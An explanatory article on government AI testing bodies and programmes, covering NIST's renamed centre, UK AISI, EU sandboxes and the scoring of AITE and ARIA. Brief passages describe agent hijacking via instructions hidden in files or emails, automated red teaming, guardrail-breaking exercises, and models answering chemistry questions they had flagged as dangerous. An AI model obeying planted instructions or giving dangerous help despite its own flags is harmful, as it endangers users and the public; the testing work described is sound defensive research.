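# National AI testbeds, safety assessment standards, and state measures against disinformation and cyber threats

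## What are AI testbeds and safety assessment standards, and who runs them?

An AI testbed is a controlled environment, with its own data, tools, rules and staff, in which testers try out AI systems. A safety assessment standard is an agreed document on how to carry out such tests and report the results. Governments began serious work on both in 2023. By then, general-purpose AI models could write essays, computer code and explanations of chemistry on request, and few people outside the companies that built them could reliably find out what else the models could do. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Singapore each have a public body for this work.

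The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, analyses the damage, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* used this comparison in November 2026 to show how little of that process exists for AI, where companies share their models voluntarily and the government has largely trusted the industry to police itself.

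### Models, systems and tests

A model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is what a developer builds around one or more models so that people can use them, with instructions, filters, a user interface and often connections to other software. America.gov, the federal services portal that President Trump launched on 29 September 2026, is a system. It uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. An agent is a system in which the model works in a loop, choosing each next step and using tools such as a web browser until it has finished a task.

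This difference affects what any test result shows. Someone who tests Gemini alone learns little about whether America.gov gives correct passport advice, and testing only America.gov reveals little about what Gemini could explain to someone planning a poisoning once the portal's instructions and filters are removed.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a testbed to study agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a file or email that an AI agent will read. According to a March presentation (NIST, 2026), its staff built a replica of Google's office suite from scratch, where attacks don't affect anyone's real mail, and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic user files.

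An evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. One example is NIST's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with its weights (the numbers it learned in training) available to download.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare systems. Scale AI made one called DualChem in partnership with NIST, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) on the questions and reported accuracy of roughly 50% in general and 67% for the best. The company's lead researcher was more surprised by another result than by the scores, which was that models usually answered questions they had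 flagged as possibly dangerous. These are Scale's own figures. Scale keeps the questions unpublished because models learn widely circulated tests and then score higher than they should.

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. NIST has automated some of this testing with an evolutionary search, which tries many attacks on an agent, keeps the most successful and varies them for the next round. It did so because fixed security benchmarks often overstate how well models withstand an attacker who adapts.

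Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering what it writes. Testing a model with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get out of it, while testing with them off shows what it can do if somebody defeats them. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that developers often give NIST's testers models with safeguards reduced or removed for this reason, and that more than 40 evaluations had been completed by May 2026.

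These terms do not have settled meanings. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and the whole exercise a "testing run", but notes in a footnote that others call the set a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. The meaning of "sandbox" varies even more. Engineers use it for an isolated part of a computer where an agent can run code without damaging anything else, while lawyers usually mean a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a developer tries out a product under a regulator's supervision.

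### Verification and validation

US agencies group these checks under the abbreviation TEVV, which stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification establishes whether developers built a system to its specification, while validation establishes whether the system serves its purpose. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* describes a NIST working group whose members are to provide tools for determining both whether AI systems meet design requirements and whether they are sufficient for their intended uses.

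The specification for software that sorts job applications might require it to process each one within a minute and ignore the applicant's name. An engineer can verify both requirements in an afternoon. Validation assesses whether the shortlist is good, which depends on what the employer wants. The International Network's guide uses hiring as an example. One firm may care most about not missing strong candidates (high recall), and another about not wasting time on weak ones (high precision). The same software could therefore pass verification at both firms but fail validation at one.

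General-purpose models make both jobs harder. A model that can draft speeches and debug software has no full specification and no single intended use to validate it against. Evaluators therefore have to choose something narrower to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and define it before they begin. Under the Network's guide, they also write down what the definition leaves out.

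### Guidance, standards and law

Documents on AI testing differ in how binding they are. Guidance is advice from a public body that companies may ignore. One example is NIST AI 800-2, a draft set of practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST took public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and the International Network based its own guide largely on it.

A standard is an agreed technical document on how to do or measure something. Committees of companies, officials and researchers usually write it within a standards organisation, and following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The United States leaves this process to the private sector, so NIST influences it by writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts for standards organisations to work on. The car comparison can mislead here because national vehicle safety "standards" are binding regulations.

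Law binds everyone it covers and carries penalties. It can also give the other two some legal effect. Under EU product law, a company that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard written to match a particular legal requirement) is presumed to have met that requirement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is somewhere between guidance and law, because companies choose whether to sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires model evaluations to meet scientific criteria, including that other people can reproduce the result.

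### The United States: three names in three years

NIST is a measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce that Congress founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It has no power to ban or recall an AI product. Two of its units deal with AI testing. The Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure AI in general, including how well software can detect deepfakes. The other evaluates frontier models and has been renamed twice.

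The Biden administration created this second unit as the US AI Safety Institute. Early in 2024 NIST added a consortium of about 200 outside organisations, which later grew to more than 280. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a pivot away from "safety". In May 2026 the consortium also dropped the word from its name.

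The 2025 change altered the centre's mandate as well as its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* makes the centre industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. It leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and assesses American and foreign models as well as the state of international competition. It is also to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", an unusual duty for a body that tests those same technologies. Yet much of the testing carried over. The US and UK institutes jointly evaluated new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, and CAISI was still testing unreleased models in 2026.

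The second renaming followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in official communications, so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order defines SI as the same technologies that US law already covers under "artificial intelligence", so the new term doesn't change what the centre tests. It can still confuse readers, because scientists use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI better than humans at every conceivable task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* points out. Agencies need not revise older documents, so both terms remain in use. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is a nine-year-old topic page with a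 new title.

Money and staffing probably limit the centre more than its name does. The Associated Press reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since. By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

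Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the agency that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the evidence for the reporting arrangement comes from those two officials.

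### Britain, the EU, Japan and Singapore

The British institute started earlier, as a government taskforce whose first progress report, in September 2023, covered eleven weeks of work. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They presented the change as a turn towards national security and crime, and said the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech.

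The UK AI Security Institute's work seems to have changed less than its new name implies. In May 2024, under the old name, it was already testing models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their skill as agents and the strength of their safeguards. A month after the renaming it set out plans for work on misuse and on loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. Alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is among the topics closest to what researchers had previously meant by "safety". In February 2026 the institute announced grants from a £27 million fund to 60 alignment projects.

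The European Commission established the EU AI Office within its own administration in 2024. Unlike the other bodies, the office has a law to enforce. It supervises how developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, partly through testing. Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, hosted by the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency. Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in May 2024. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which both regulates and promotes the industry, separately publishes a starter kit for firms that want to test applications built on language models.

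These governments meet in the International Network, which they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network has since replaced "safety" in its title with "measurement, evaluation and science" and says it has refocused on the science behind evaluations. The members' common ground is narrow, as the Network's guide shows. It covers automated tests but not red teaming, tests of how a model is inclined to behave, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so members could agree on how to run a test but disagree about which scores are worrying.

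### Why disinformation and cyberattacks come into it

The skills that let language models write convincing customer emails and repair faulty code can also be used to write convincing fraudulent emails and look for faults to exploit. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password, draws on both persuasion and hacking. NIST lists targeted phishing among the threats that AI creates or worsens, along with self-adapting malware and automated attacks.

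The same agencies often measure AI's abilities in both cyber operations and disinformation. CAISI's mandate covers cybersecurity and "malign foreign influence", and it has published findings that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek advance Chinese Communist Party narratives. It also chairs a taskforce on the national security risks of AI. In March 2026 the taskforce's members included the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security, including its cyber defence agency. UK AISI announced a partnership with the voice-generation company ElevenLabs in February 2026 to study the security and social effects of synthetic speech.

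The American mandate on influence, however, covers only influence "arising from use of adversaries' SI systems", such as a Chinese chatbot with a political slant. It does not cover a foreign propaganda office that writes its posts with an American model. The White House's AI Action Plan, released in July 2025, also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI Risk Management Framework, the agency's general guidance on handling AI risks. Even so, one task group in the renamed consortium is to work on misinformation from language models, with the aim of making them reliable enough for intelligence analysts.

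Testing would not be enough on its own, even under a broader mandate. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards, and no government can recall the copies. Evaluators can warn that a model writes working attack code, but others have to fix the software it would attack and respond to fabricated videos already in circulation. States therefore also adopt measures to protect the people and systems that could be harmed, such as labels on AI-made content and duties on the operators of power grids and hospitals.

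## How does a test in a national testbed run, step by step?

NIST has tested other organisations' technology for decades, including fingerprint matching, speech recognition, machine translation and face recognition. According to *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024), NIST usually sets a common task, gives every entrant the same data and scoring rule, and holds regular workshops to plan the next round.

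Two current programmes apply this tradition to AI. The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) announced on 27 July 2026, gives models questions that their developers have never seen and compares the answers with a key. In Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), whose pilot report came out in November 2025, people talk to finished chatbots and other people judge the conversations.

### Why NIST keeps the AITE questions secret

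AITE runs on sequestered data, test data that the tester keeps secret to prevent contamination (the presence of test material in a model's training data). Scale AI keeps its chemistry questions unpublished for the same reason.

Secrecy also lets NIST use data that the owner would not publish. NIST (2026) lists this among the purposes in AITE's road map. For example, a hospital could find out how well models read its scans without giving the scans to any developer.

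The secrecy can still fail. NIST asks data providers for an original dataset that is inaccessible to others, but the provider has its own copy and could train a model on it. If the model being tested runs on the developer's computers, NIST also has to send all the test questions there, and the developer could save them. NIST could prevent this by running the model itself, which is simple when the weights are available to download and harder when a company keeps them private.

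### From submission to leaderboard

In one of AITE's two tracks, data providers bring a dataset from their own field and a task for models to carry out on it. In the early phases, NIST chooses among these proposals based on how easily it can add each test and how much impact it expects the test to have. The provider then learns how leading models perform on its problem without having to build and run an evaluation itself.

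Model providers accept a participation agreement and connect their model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed set of commands that one program uses to send requests to another. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* opens the tests to any model that can work with the API and meets the evaluation criteria. But the first three tests combine images with written instructions and require written answers, so a model that can only read text cannot take part.

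NIST tests the models in the order they are submitted, as its capacity allows. It treats submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not classified. Government agencies with operational data of this kind may have to wait, however, because the road map lists sufficient security for such data as an aim of the finished programme.

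During the test, the model receives each question with its instruction, and NIST compares the answers with reference answers and computes a score. It then uses a technique called bootstrapping to estimate how much the score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. In its simplest form, a computer draws the same number of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and computes the score again. It does this many times, and the range containing the middle 95% of these scores is the 95% confidence interval. This interval doesn't account for wrong reference answers, or for instructions that a model would have handled better if they had been worded differently.

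Under the rules in NIST's *AITE Overview*, the results of all submitted systems go on the programme's website with the names of the submitting organisations. Each leaderboard entry will list the dataset, task, model name, metric, score and uncertainty, and NIST will update its general reports at least once a year. Developers therefore cannot publish only their good results. But entry is voluntary, so the publication rule may deter developers who expect to do badly. NIST also intends to evaluate open-source models, which could partly make up for their absence.

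The road map divides AITE's growth into four phases without dates, since the timing depends on capacity and on how many organisations take part:

- In the first phase, NIST accepts a very limited number of outside tests and models, mainly to practise working with collaborators.
- In the second, it accepts a small number and tries to widen the range of tasks, types of data and scoring methods.
- In the third, it accepts a large number and works on handling the volume.
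- In the fourth, it keeps adding tests and adapts to new needs.

NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests and a fully automated process.

### The first three tasks

The first task, from quantum physics, involves quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons and might serve as parts of quantum computers. Researchers tune the dots by adjusting voltages, which takes a lot of time and expert intuition. They work from a charge stability diagram, which shows how a dot's electrical response changes with the voltages. In the test specification (NIST, 2026), the model receives a small piece of such a diagram and estimates the probabilities that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot.

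The test has 641 of these images. An algorithm turned each diagram into a line drawing, and a method from established physics then calculated how probable each state was. Four experts independently inspected all the diagrams and agreed with the labels. The score is the mean squared error. The scorer subtracts the reference probabilities from the model's three probabilities for each image, squares the differences, and averages the squares over all three probabilities and all images. A perfect model scores 0.

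The genomics task concerns variants, the places where a person's DNA differs from a reference genome. Software finds variants by lining up fragments of the person's DNA against the reference, and it makes mistakes. Each of the 10,000 questions in NIST (2026) gives the model a picture of the sequencing data for a small region and a written list of supposed variants, and the model must judge whether the whole list is correct. The reference answers come from highly accurate genome reconstructions that use several sequencing technologies, and an expert spot-checked the data.

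On this task, a model can err by accepting a list that contains a mistake (a miss) or rejecting a correct list (a false alarm). The score is the average of the two error rates, so a model cannot do well by always giving the answer that is more common in the test.

The third task could matter to an emergency dispatcher with too many cameras to watch. NIST (2026) gives the model three still frames from a video and asks whether they show evidence of a public safety event. The 9,000 frames, in 3,000 sets of three, come from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance, which people watched and labelled. Where there is an event, the frames show its start, middle and end. The task therefore leaves out a large part of a dispatcher's problem, which is finding the relevant stretch of video.

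The video score also combines misses and false alarms, but with very unequal weights. The specification sets the cost of a miss at 1 and the cost of a false alarm at 20, and assumes that an event is taking place 1% of the time. After some algebra, the formula is:

score = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

The 1,980 is 20 times 99, because there are 99 moments without an event for every moment with one. A model that always answers "no" misses every event, raises no false alarms and scores exactly 1.

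### The first scores

In August 2026, when the evaluation period opened, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed one entry, "Example Model 1". This is an open-source model from autumn 2025, and its results date from 1 May, before the launch. NIST does not publish the scores a model would get by ignoring the images, but they can be calculated from the formulas. Lower scores are better in all three tests.

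| Test | Example model's score | 95% interval | Score without looking at the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 0.27 | 0.24 to 0.30 | at most 0.222 |
| Genome variants | 0.5606 | 0.5492 to 0.5721 | 0.5 |
| Public safety video | 0.0688 | 0.0309 to 0.104 | 1 |

On quantum dots, the example model did worse than a program that gives every state a probability of one third. It may still have learned something from the images, because the squared error punishes confident mistakes heavily. If the reference labels were all certain, a model that always put 100% on one state and was right about 60% of the time would score 0.27. That accuracy would be well above the one in three expected from guessing, but the probabilities would be useless for tuning a device.

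The genomics score is harder to explain. A model that always gave the same answer would score 0.5, and the whole confidence interval is above that. The example model was wrong slightly more often than chance, and reversing all its answers would have given a score of about 0.44. It may have picked up a real pattern in the images and drawn the wrong conclusion from it, or misread the question.

How good the video score of 0.0688 is depends on the weights. With at most 3,000 sets of frames that don't show an event, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66 to the score. The score is therefore possible only if the model raised no false alarms in the test and missed about 7% of the events, or if NIST used different weights from the published ones. The published weights are odd because they treat one false alarm as 20 times as bad as one missed emergency, when a dispatcher would probably want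 the reverse. Reversing that ratio would lower the multiplier on the false alarm rate from 1,980 to about 5. The text around the formula also mentions matching a "target individual", apparently a leftover from an identity-recognition test, so the weights may deserve another look before models compete on them.

NIST warns that AITE has few datasets and tasks, and that users should not expect similar performance on new ones. It hopes that some generalisation will be possible in some circumstances once there are many tests. Results may not carry over even within one field. For example, NIST chose difficult regions of the genome for the genomics test, because most of the genome contains no variants. The error rates therefore do not describe how a model would perform on a whole genome. NIST also says that a result is not an endorsement of any product.

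### Testing people and chatbots together

Unlike AITE's questions, many requests to a chatbot have no reference answer, and a wrong answer does harm only if somebody sees it, believes it and acts on it. Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, therefore designed the test to evaluate a model together with the people using it. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

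The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk. TV Spoilers applications had to discuss a television series without revealing anything after a certain episode, which represented the risk of leaking dangerous or private information. Meal Planner applications had to adapt recipes to people's diets and allergies, which represented the risk of serving some groups worse than others. Pathfinder applications had to give correct travel advice, which tested for confident false statements.

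NIST chose stand-ins partly because it won't run tests with real personal data, and partly because it wanted scenarios it could reuse for years. For each scenario, it wrote a "test packet" of rules on what the application should provide and withhold. A television chatbot, for example, broke its rules by revealing an ending, but also by refusing to discuss episodes the user had already seen. A developer therefore could not pass with a chatbot that refused everything.

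### Connecting an application

The technical requirements were modest. An application had to hold a text conversation, accept messages of at least 512 characters, and answer without human help. It could adapt to the user during a session, but had to start each session in the same state so that one tester's conversation could not influence another's.

NIST supplied a basic user interface, which each team adapted to its own technology. NIST's slides for participants list three commands for the connection, which open a session, send a message and get the response, and close the session. Each team hosted its application online and gave NIST a key to use it. NIST sent the testers' messages to the application and logged the conversations for the judges. Sending messages outside NIST would be a weakness in AITE, where the questions are secret, but it mattered less in ARIA because people made up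 most of the messages as they went along.

The plan also barred participants from advertising that they took part or making claims about performance. Each application had to go through all three levels of testing, but its developer could choose which scenarios to enter.

### Fixed prompts, attackers and ordinary users

At the first level, which NIST calls model testing, the application received a short script to check that it worked as its developer claimed. NIST (2025) published the scripts. The television script had three prompts about the plot of *Friends*, without spoilers beyond season 4, episode 22, and the love interests of two characters. The travel script had five prompts about a weekend trip to Baltimore, including how to change the route for a friend in a wheelchair. The meal script had eight prompts about burgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with changes for a vegetarian,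 a person with a nut allergy and a person with coeliac disease.

At the second level, NIST instructed red teamers to break each application's guardrails, for example by getting the travel application to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. Afterwards they reported how many attacks they tried, how many succeeded, how much effort the attacks took and whether it was obvious when one had worked. The last point matters because a user who doesn't notice a false answer may act on it.

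The third level was field testing with ordinary users. They began with a conversation on a topic of their choice, then used an application for each scenario until they felt they had the information they needed. A questionnaire asked how helpful, accurate and complete the information was, and whether they had noticed spoilers, unsuitable food or false travel advice. It also asked how likely they were to watch the show, cook the meal or take the trip, which fixed prompts can't measure. Under NIST's rules for research on people, its Research Protections Office had to approve the tests before anyone enrolled.

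*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. The field testers knew they were in a test and were following a task that NIST had given them, so the test only approximated ordinary use.

### Judging the conversations

Seven trained annotators read the conversations and answered questions about them. NIST reports 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues, where a dialogue is one tester's exchange with one application. The annotations covered five categories. Four annotators produced 964 on risk, two produced 391 on how useful the answers were, and the other three categories had between 62 and 100 each.

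One question in the risk category was whether the application had violated its guardrails. Annotators answered "yes" 185 times and "no" 445 times. They could not determine the answer 111 times, and an earlier answer made the question irrelevant in another 223 annotations.

NIST published a second set of counts after calibration, which in annotation work usually means that annotators compare their decisions and agree on how to apply the criteria. There were now 49 "yes" and 218 "no" answers, and no undecided ones remained. The share of violations among definite answers fell from 29% to 18%.

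The difference could mean that annotators were too quick to see violations before they agreed on a definition. But there were also 630 definite answers before calibration and only 267 after. The calibrated decisions can cover at most 267 of the 508 dialogues, so part of the fall could come from which dialogues they cover. In either case, a reader who saw only the first count would think much worse of the applications, although both counts come from the same set of conversations. Anyone reporting a violation rate from human judges should therefore say whether they calibrated the judgements.

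### Working out a CoRIx score

ARIA combines the answers from annotators and testers in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which arranges the numbers in a tree. Every answer becomes a number between 0 and 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. NIST first combines the answers to each question, then the questions for each group (annotators or testers), then the two groups at each level of testing, and finally the three levels, where it takes the highest score. The earlier steps use means, or medians for some of the field-testing data (Greenberg et al.). In the pilot, the tree measured only how valid and reliable an application was.

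The travel application gives a simple example. For red teaming, the annotators' answers to eight questions averaged 3.52. The red teamers' own answers scored 1.98 on how many attacks succeeded and 2.50 on how relevant the responses were, which gives a mean of 2.24. The red-teaming score is the mean of the two groups:

(3.52 + 2.24) / 2 = 2.88

The field testing score is calculated the same way, with 3.06 from annotators and 1.67 from users giving 2.36. The fixed-prompt score of 0.72 comes from annotators alone, because an engineer ran the script and there were no users to ask. The application's overall score is 2.88, the highest of 0.72, 2.88 and 2.36. Taking the highest score also gives the published overall scores for the other two examples.

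| | Pathfinder (application A) | TV Spoilers (application B) | Meal Planner (application C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall (the highest) | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Taking the highest score makes sense because if an application is easy to attack, good results on a short script shouldn't cancel that out, as they would in an average. But the overall score then reflects only one of the three levels. If the developers of the travel application fixed every problem found in field testing, its overall score would still be 2.88. The highest of several uncertain numbers also tends to be too high, because an error that raises a number makes it more likely to be the highest.

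The meal planner shows how much this can matter. Its score of 6.30 comes entirely from the fixed prompts, and Greenberg and colleagues say that the high scores on those prompts came from small samples. It scored only 3.39 with red teamers, who were trying to make it fail, and 2.80 with ordinary users. The researchers suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, that the model may handle single automated prompts badly, or that the prompts may not reflect how people plan meals. The last two explanations are plausible because several prompts in the script read like replies in a conversation, such as the one that begins "Actually, this is what I meant". If the application received these prompts without the earlier messages, even a good meal planner would struggle.

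The choice of average also affects the scores. For the TV application, field testers' answers to five questions scored 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0.00. NIST used the median, 5.00, and the field-testing score came to 4.29. With the mean, 3.33, the field-testing score would have been about 3.46, and the overall score would have been the 3.55 from red teaming.

Of those five answers, the zero was for seeing spoilers, so the users strongly disagreed that the application had revealed any. The three 5.00s were for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, and seem to correspond to the middle of a seven-point scale. The overall score of 4.29, which Greenberg and colleagues interpret as potentially moderate risk, thus came partly from people who found the answers mediocre and noticed no spoilers. Somebody who cares mainly about leaks of private information would want the spoiler answer on its own.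 The tree's main advantage over a single number is that it keeps that answer available.

### Why the applications have no ranking

NIST says comparisons between the three columns are not meaningful because each application had a different task. The difference between the meal planner's 6.30 and the travel application's 2.88 could reflect a worse application, a harder task or a harsher script, and the data don't separate these explanations. Greenberg and colleagues add that the pilot did not calculate the uncertainty of its scores, so the scores describe each application but do not rank them.

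Some of the detailed scores are also nearly identical across the applications. On a question about superfluous information, the three applications scored 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing and 4.69 each in red teaming. Three chatbots doing different jobs are unlikely to be so similar. The category that includes this question had only 65 annotations from two annotators, so a lack of data may partly explain the similarity.

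Even with the same task and plenty of data, the trees would not always produce a ranking. Under the mathematical definition that Greenberg and colleagues use, one tree is lower than another only if its score is no higher at every point. Suppose that the travel and television applications had done the same task. The travel application has the lower score overall and at all three levels of testing, but its users scored 3.33 on whether they had noticed the problem that the scenario was about, compared with zero for the television application, so neither would rank first. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering. It suits a buyer who needs to know which risk each product has, but it cannot produce a conventional leaderboard.

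### What a buyer could do with the results

Suppose a city wants software to help its emergency dispatchers watch cameras. AITE scores would let it compare several models on the same questions, with a measure of uncertainty, and the models would be unlikely to have trained on the answers. The scores would not measure how the models perform on the city's own cameras, or how tired dispatchers respond to repeated false alarms. The city could address the first problem by giving NIST its own video as a data provider, if NIST accepted the dataset.

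An ARIA-style test could examine the second problem by having dispatchers use the system, recording what they do and asking them why. It would cost more because it needs people at every stage, and its results would probably be less precise. Its conclusions would also depend on the scenario. ARIA's pilot did not test whether performance on the stand-in predicts performance on the real risk. Developers train models specifically to refuse dangerous requests but rarely to withhold spoilers, so an application's handling of spoilers may not show how it handles dangerous requests. It may keep the ending of a television series secret and still explain something dangerous. Partly for this reason, governments' tests for dangerous abilities use the real subject matter.

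Neither programme would give the city a pass or fail result. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues write that NIST does not set thresholds or recommend the best technique for a purpose, and NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification. GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that later versions will let agencies and industries adapt the robustness scores to their own tolerance for risk. The city would then have to decide how many missed emergencies it could accept.

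The programmes also differ in what other testers can reuse. AITE must keep its questions secret while it uses them, so outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. ARIA's designers planned to publish anonymised dialogues after each round, which would let other researchers repeat the judging but also make the dialogues available as training data. In August 2026 NIST opened a draft evaluation framework, TEVV-Athlon, for public comment (NIST, 2026). In September it added a narrower planning manual that sets out the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation for others to use.

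## Where can ordinary developers and public buyers test AI systems?

NIST's AITE and ARIA have so far accepted few outside entrants and certify none of them. Companies that make everyday AI products need someone to test the finished product, and many also need a regulator to explain which rules apply to it. Public buyers need to know how a model performs on their own staff's work.

In an EU regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises the testing of AI systems. Singapore matches companies with specialist testing firms, and the United States is preparing tests on an AI platform for its own civil servants. In October 2026, Dubai opened a sandbox in which companies may also seek exemptions from existing rules.

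| Scheme | Who may enter | What they test | What they receive | Legal relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulatory sandboxes | Providers of AI systems that are new to the market or substantially changed | An AI system, under a plan agreed with the regulator | Guidance, written proof of the tests and an exit report | No fines for breaches of the AI Act during the sandbox, if the provider follows the regulator's guidance in good faith |
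| Singapore's assurance sandbox | Companies that build or deploy generative AI applications | The application, not the model underneath | Practical guidance and a specialist tester | None among its stated aims |
| USAi, United States | Federal agencies | Models and tools for government work | Help with benchmarks, plus guidelines and checklists | None |
| Dubai's AI Sandbox | Local and foreign companies with at least a basic working product | AI products in real settings | Technical, policy and commercial advice | Possible exemptions, if the authorities approve |

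### The EU's sandboxes

Regulatory sandboxes began in British financial regulation in 2016, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a research note for the European Parliament. They helped financial technology companies whose products did not fit existing rules well. The EU instead created its sandboxes in a new law written for AI, so they mainly help companies work out what that law requires.

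Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox operating by 2 August 2027. The deadline was 2 August 2026 until the amendments of July 2026 extended it. States may share a sandbox or join an existing one that covers their country equally well. The amended text, published as *Chapter VI* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, also allows the EU AI Office to open a sandbox for the AI systems it supervises.

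The European Commission adopted detailed rules on 10 November 2026, three months after the original deadline. *KI-forordningen* (2026), on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the Commission's reasons. One aim was to make all the sandboxes work alike, so that authorities in one country can recognise results from another.

### A start-up's route through a sandbox

A start-up that makes software for sorting job applications can apply to a sandbox if it has not yet put the software on the market, or has changed it substantially since doing so. The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, and its duties for such systems apply from December 2027. A company from outside the EU would also need a representative in the EU who accepts responsibility in writing for following the rules, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek business report.

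The national authority then compares the applications. It considers how unclear the law is for each product and how much regulators could learn from the project and apply to the rest of the sector. It also considers the public interest, the system's novelty and maturity, and the authority's own capacity. Small firms that meet the criteria get priority. Rejected applicants can appeal.

Small and medium-sized companies and public bodies participate free of charge, except for unusual costs, which the authority must announce beforehand. Larger companies may have to pay what their participation actually costs the authority.

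Before testing starts, the start-up and the authority agree a sandbox plan with objectives, methods, a time limit and safeguards. For recruitment software, the plan might specify which past applications the start-up will use and how it will check whether the software ranks men above women. Because those applications contain personal data, the data protection authority would supervise their use. The plan can also include a trial with real employers and applicants. If a serious risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears and cannot be fixed, the authority must suspend the project and tell the AI Office why.

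At the end, the start-up receives an exit report on the tests, their results and the lessons from them. On request, it also gets written proof of the activities it completed successfully. It can use both documents in its conformity assessment, where a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

However, neither document is an approval or gives a system the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard. Assessors should view the documents favourably and speed up their work "to a reasonable extent", so the time a start-up saves will depend on its assessor.

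Legal protection is also limited. According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), participants who follow the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines for breaches during the sandbox period but remain fully liable for damage to other people. If a court awarded damages to applicants whom the software had unfairly rejected during a live trial, the start-up would have to pay.

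A city that buys finished software could not test it in a sandbox, because the product would already be on the market. But the Act also counts a public authority as a provider if it has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A city that commissions its own recruitment software could therefore apply to a sandbox before using it, on the same free terms as a start-up.

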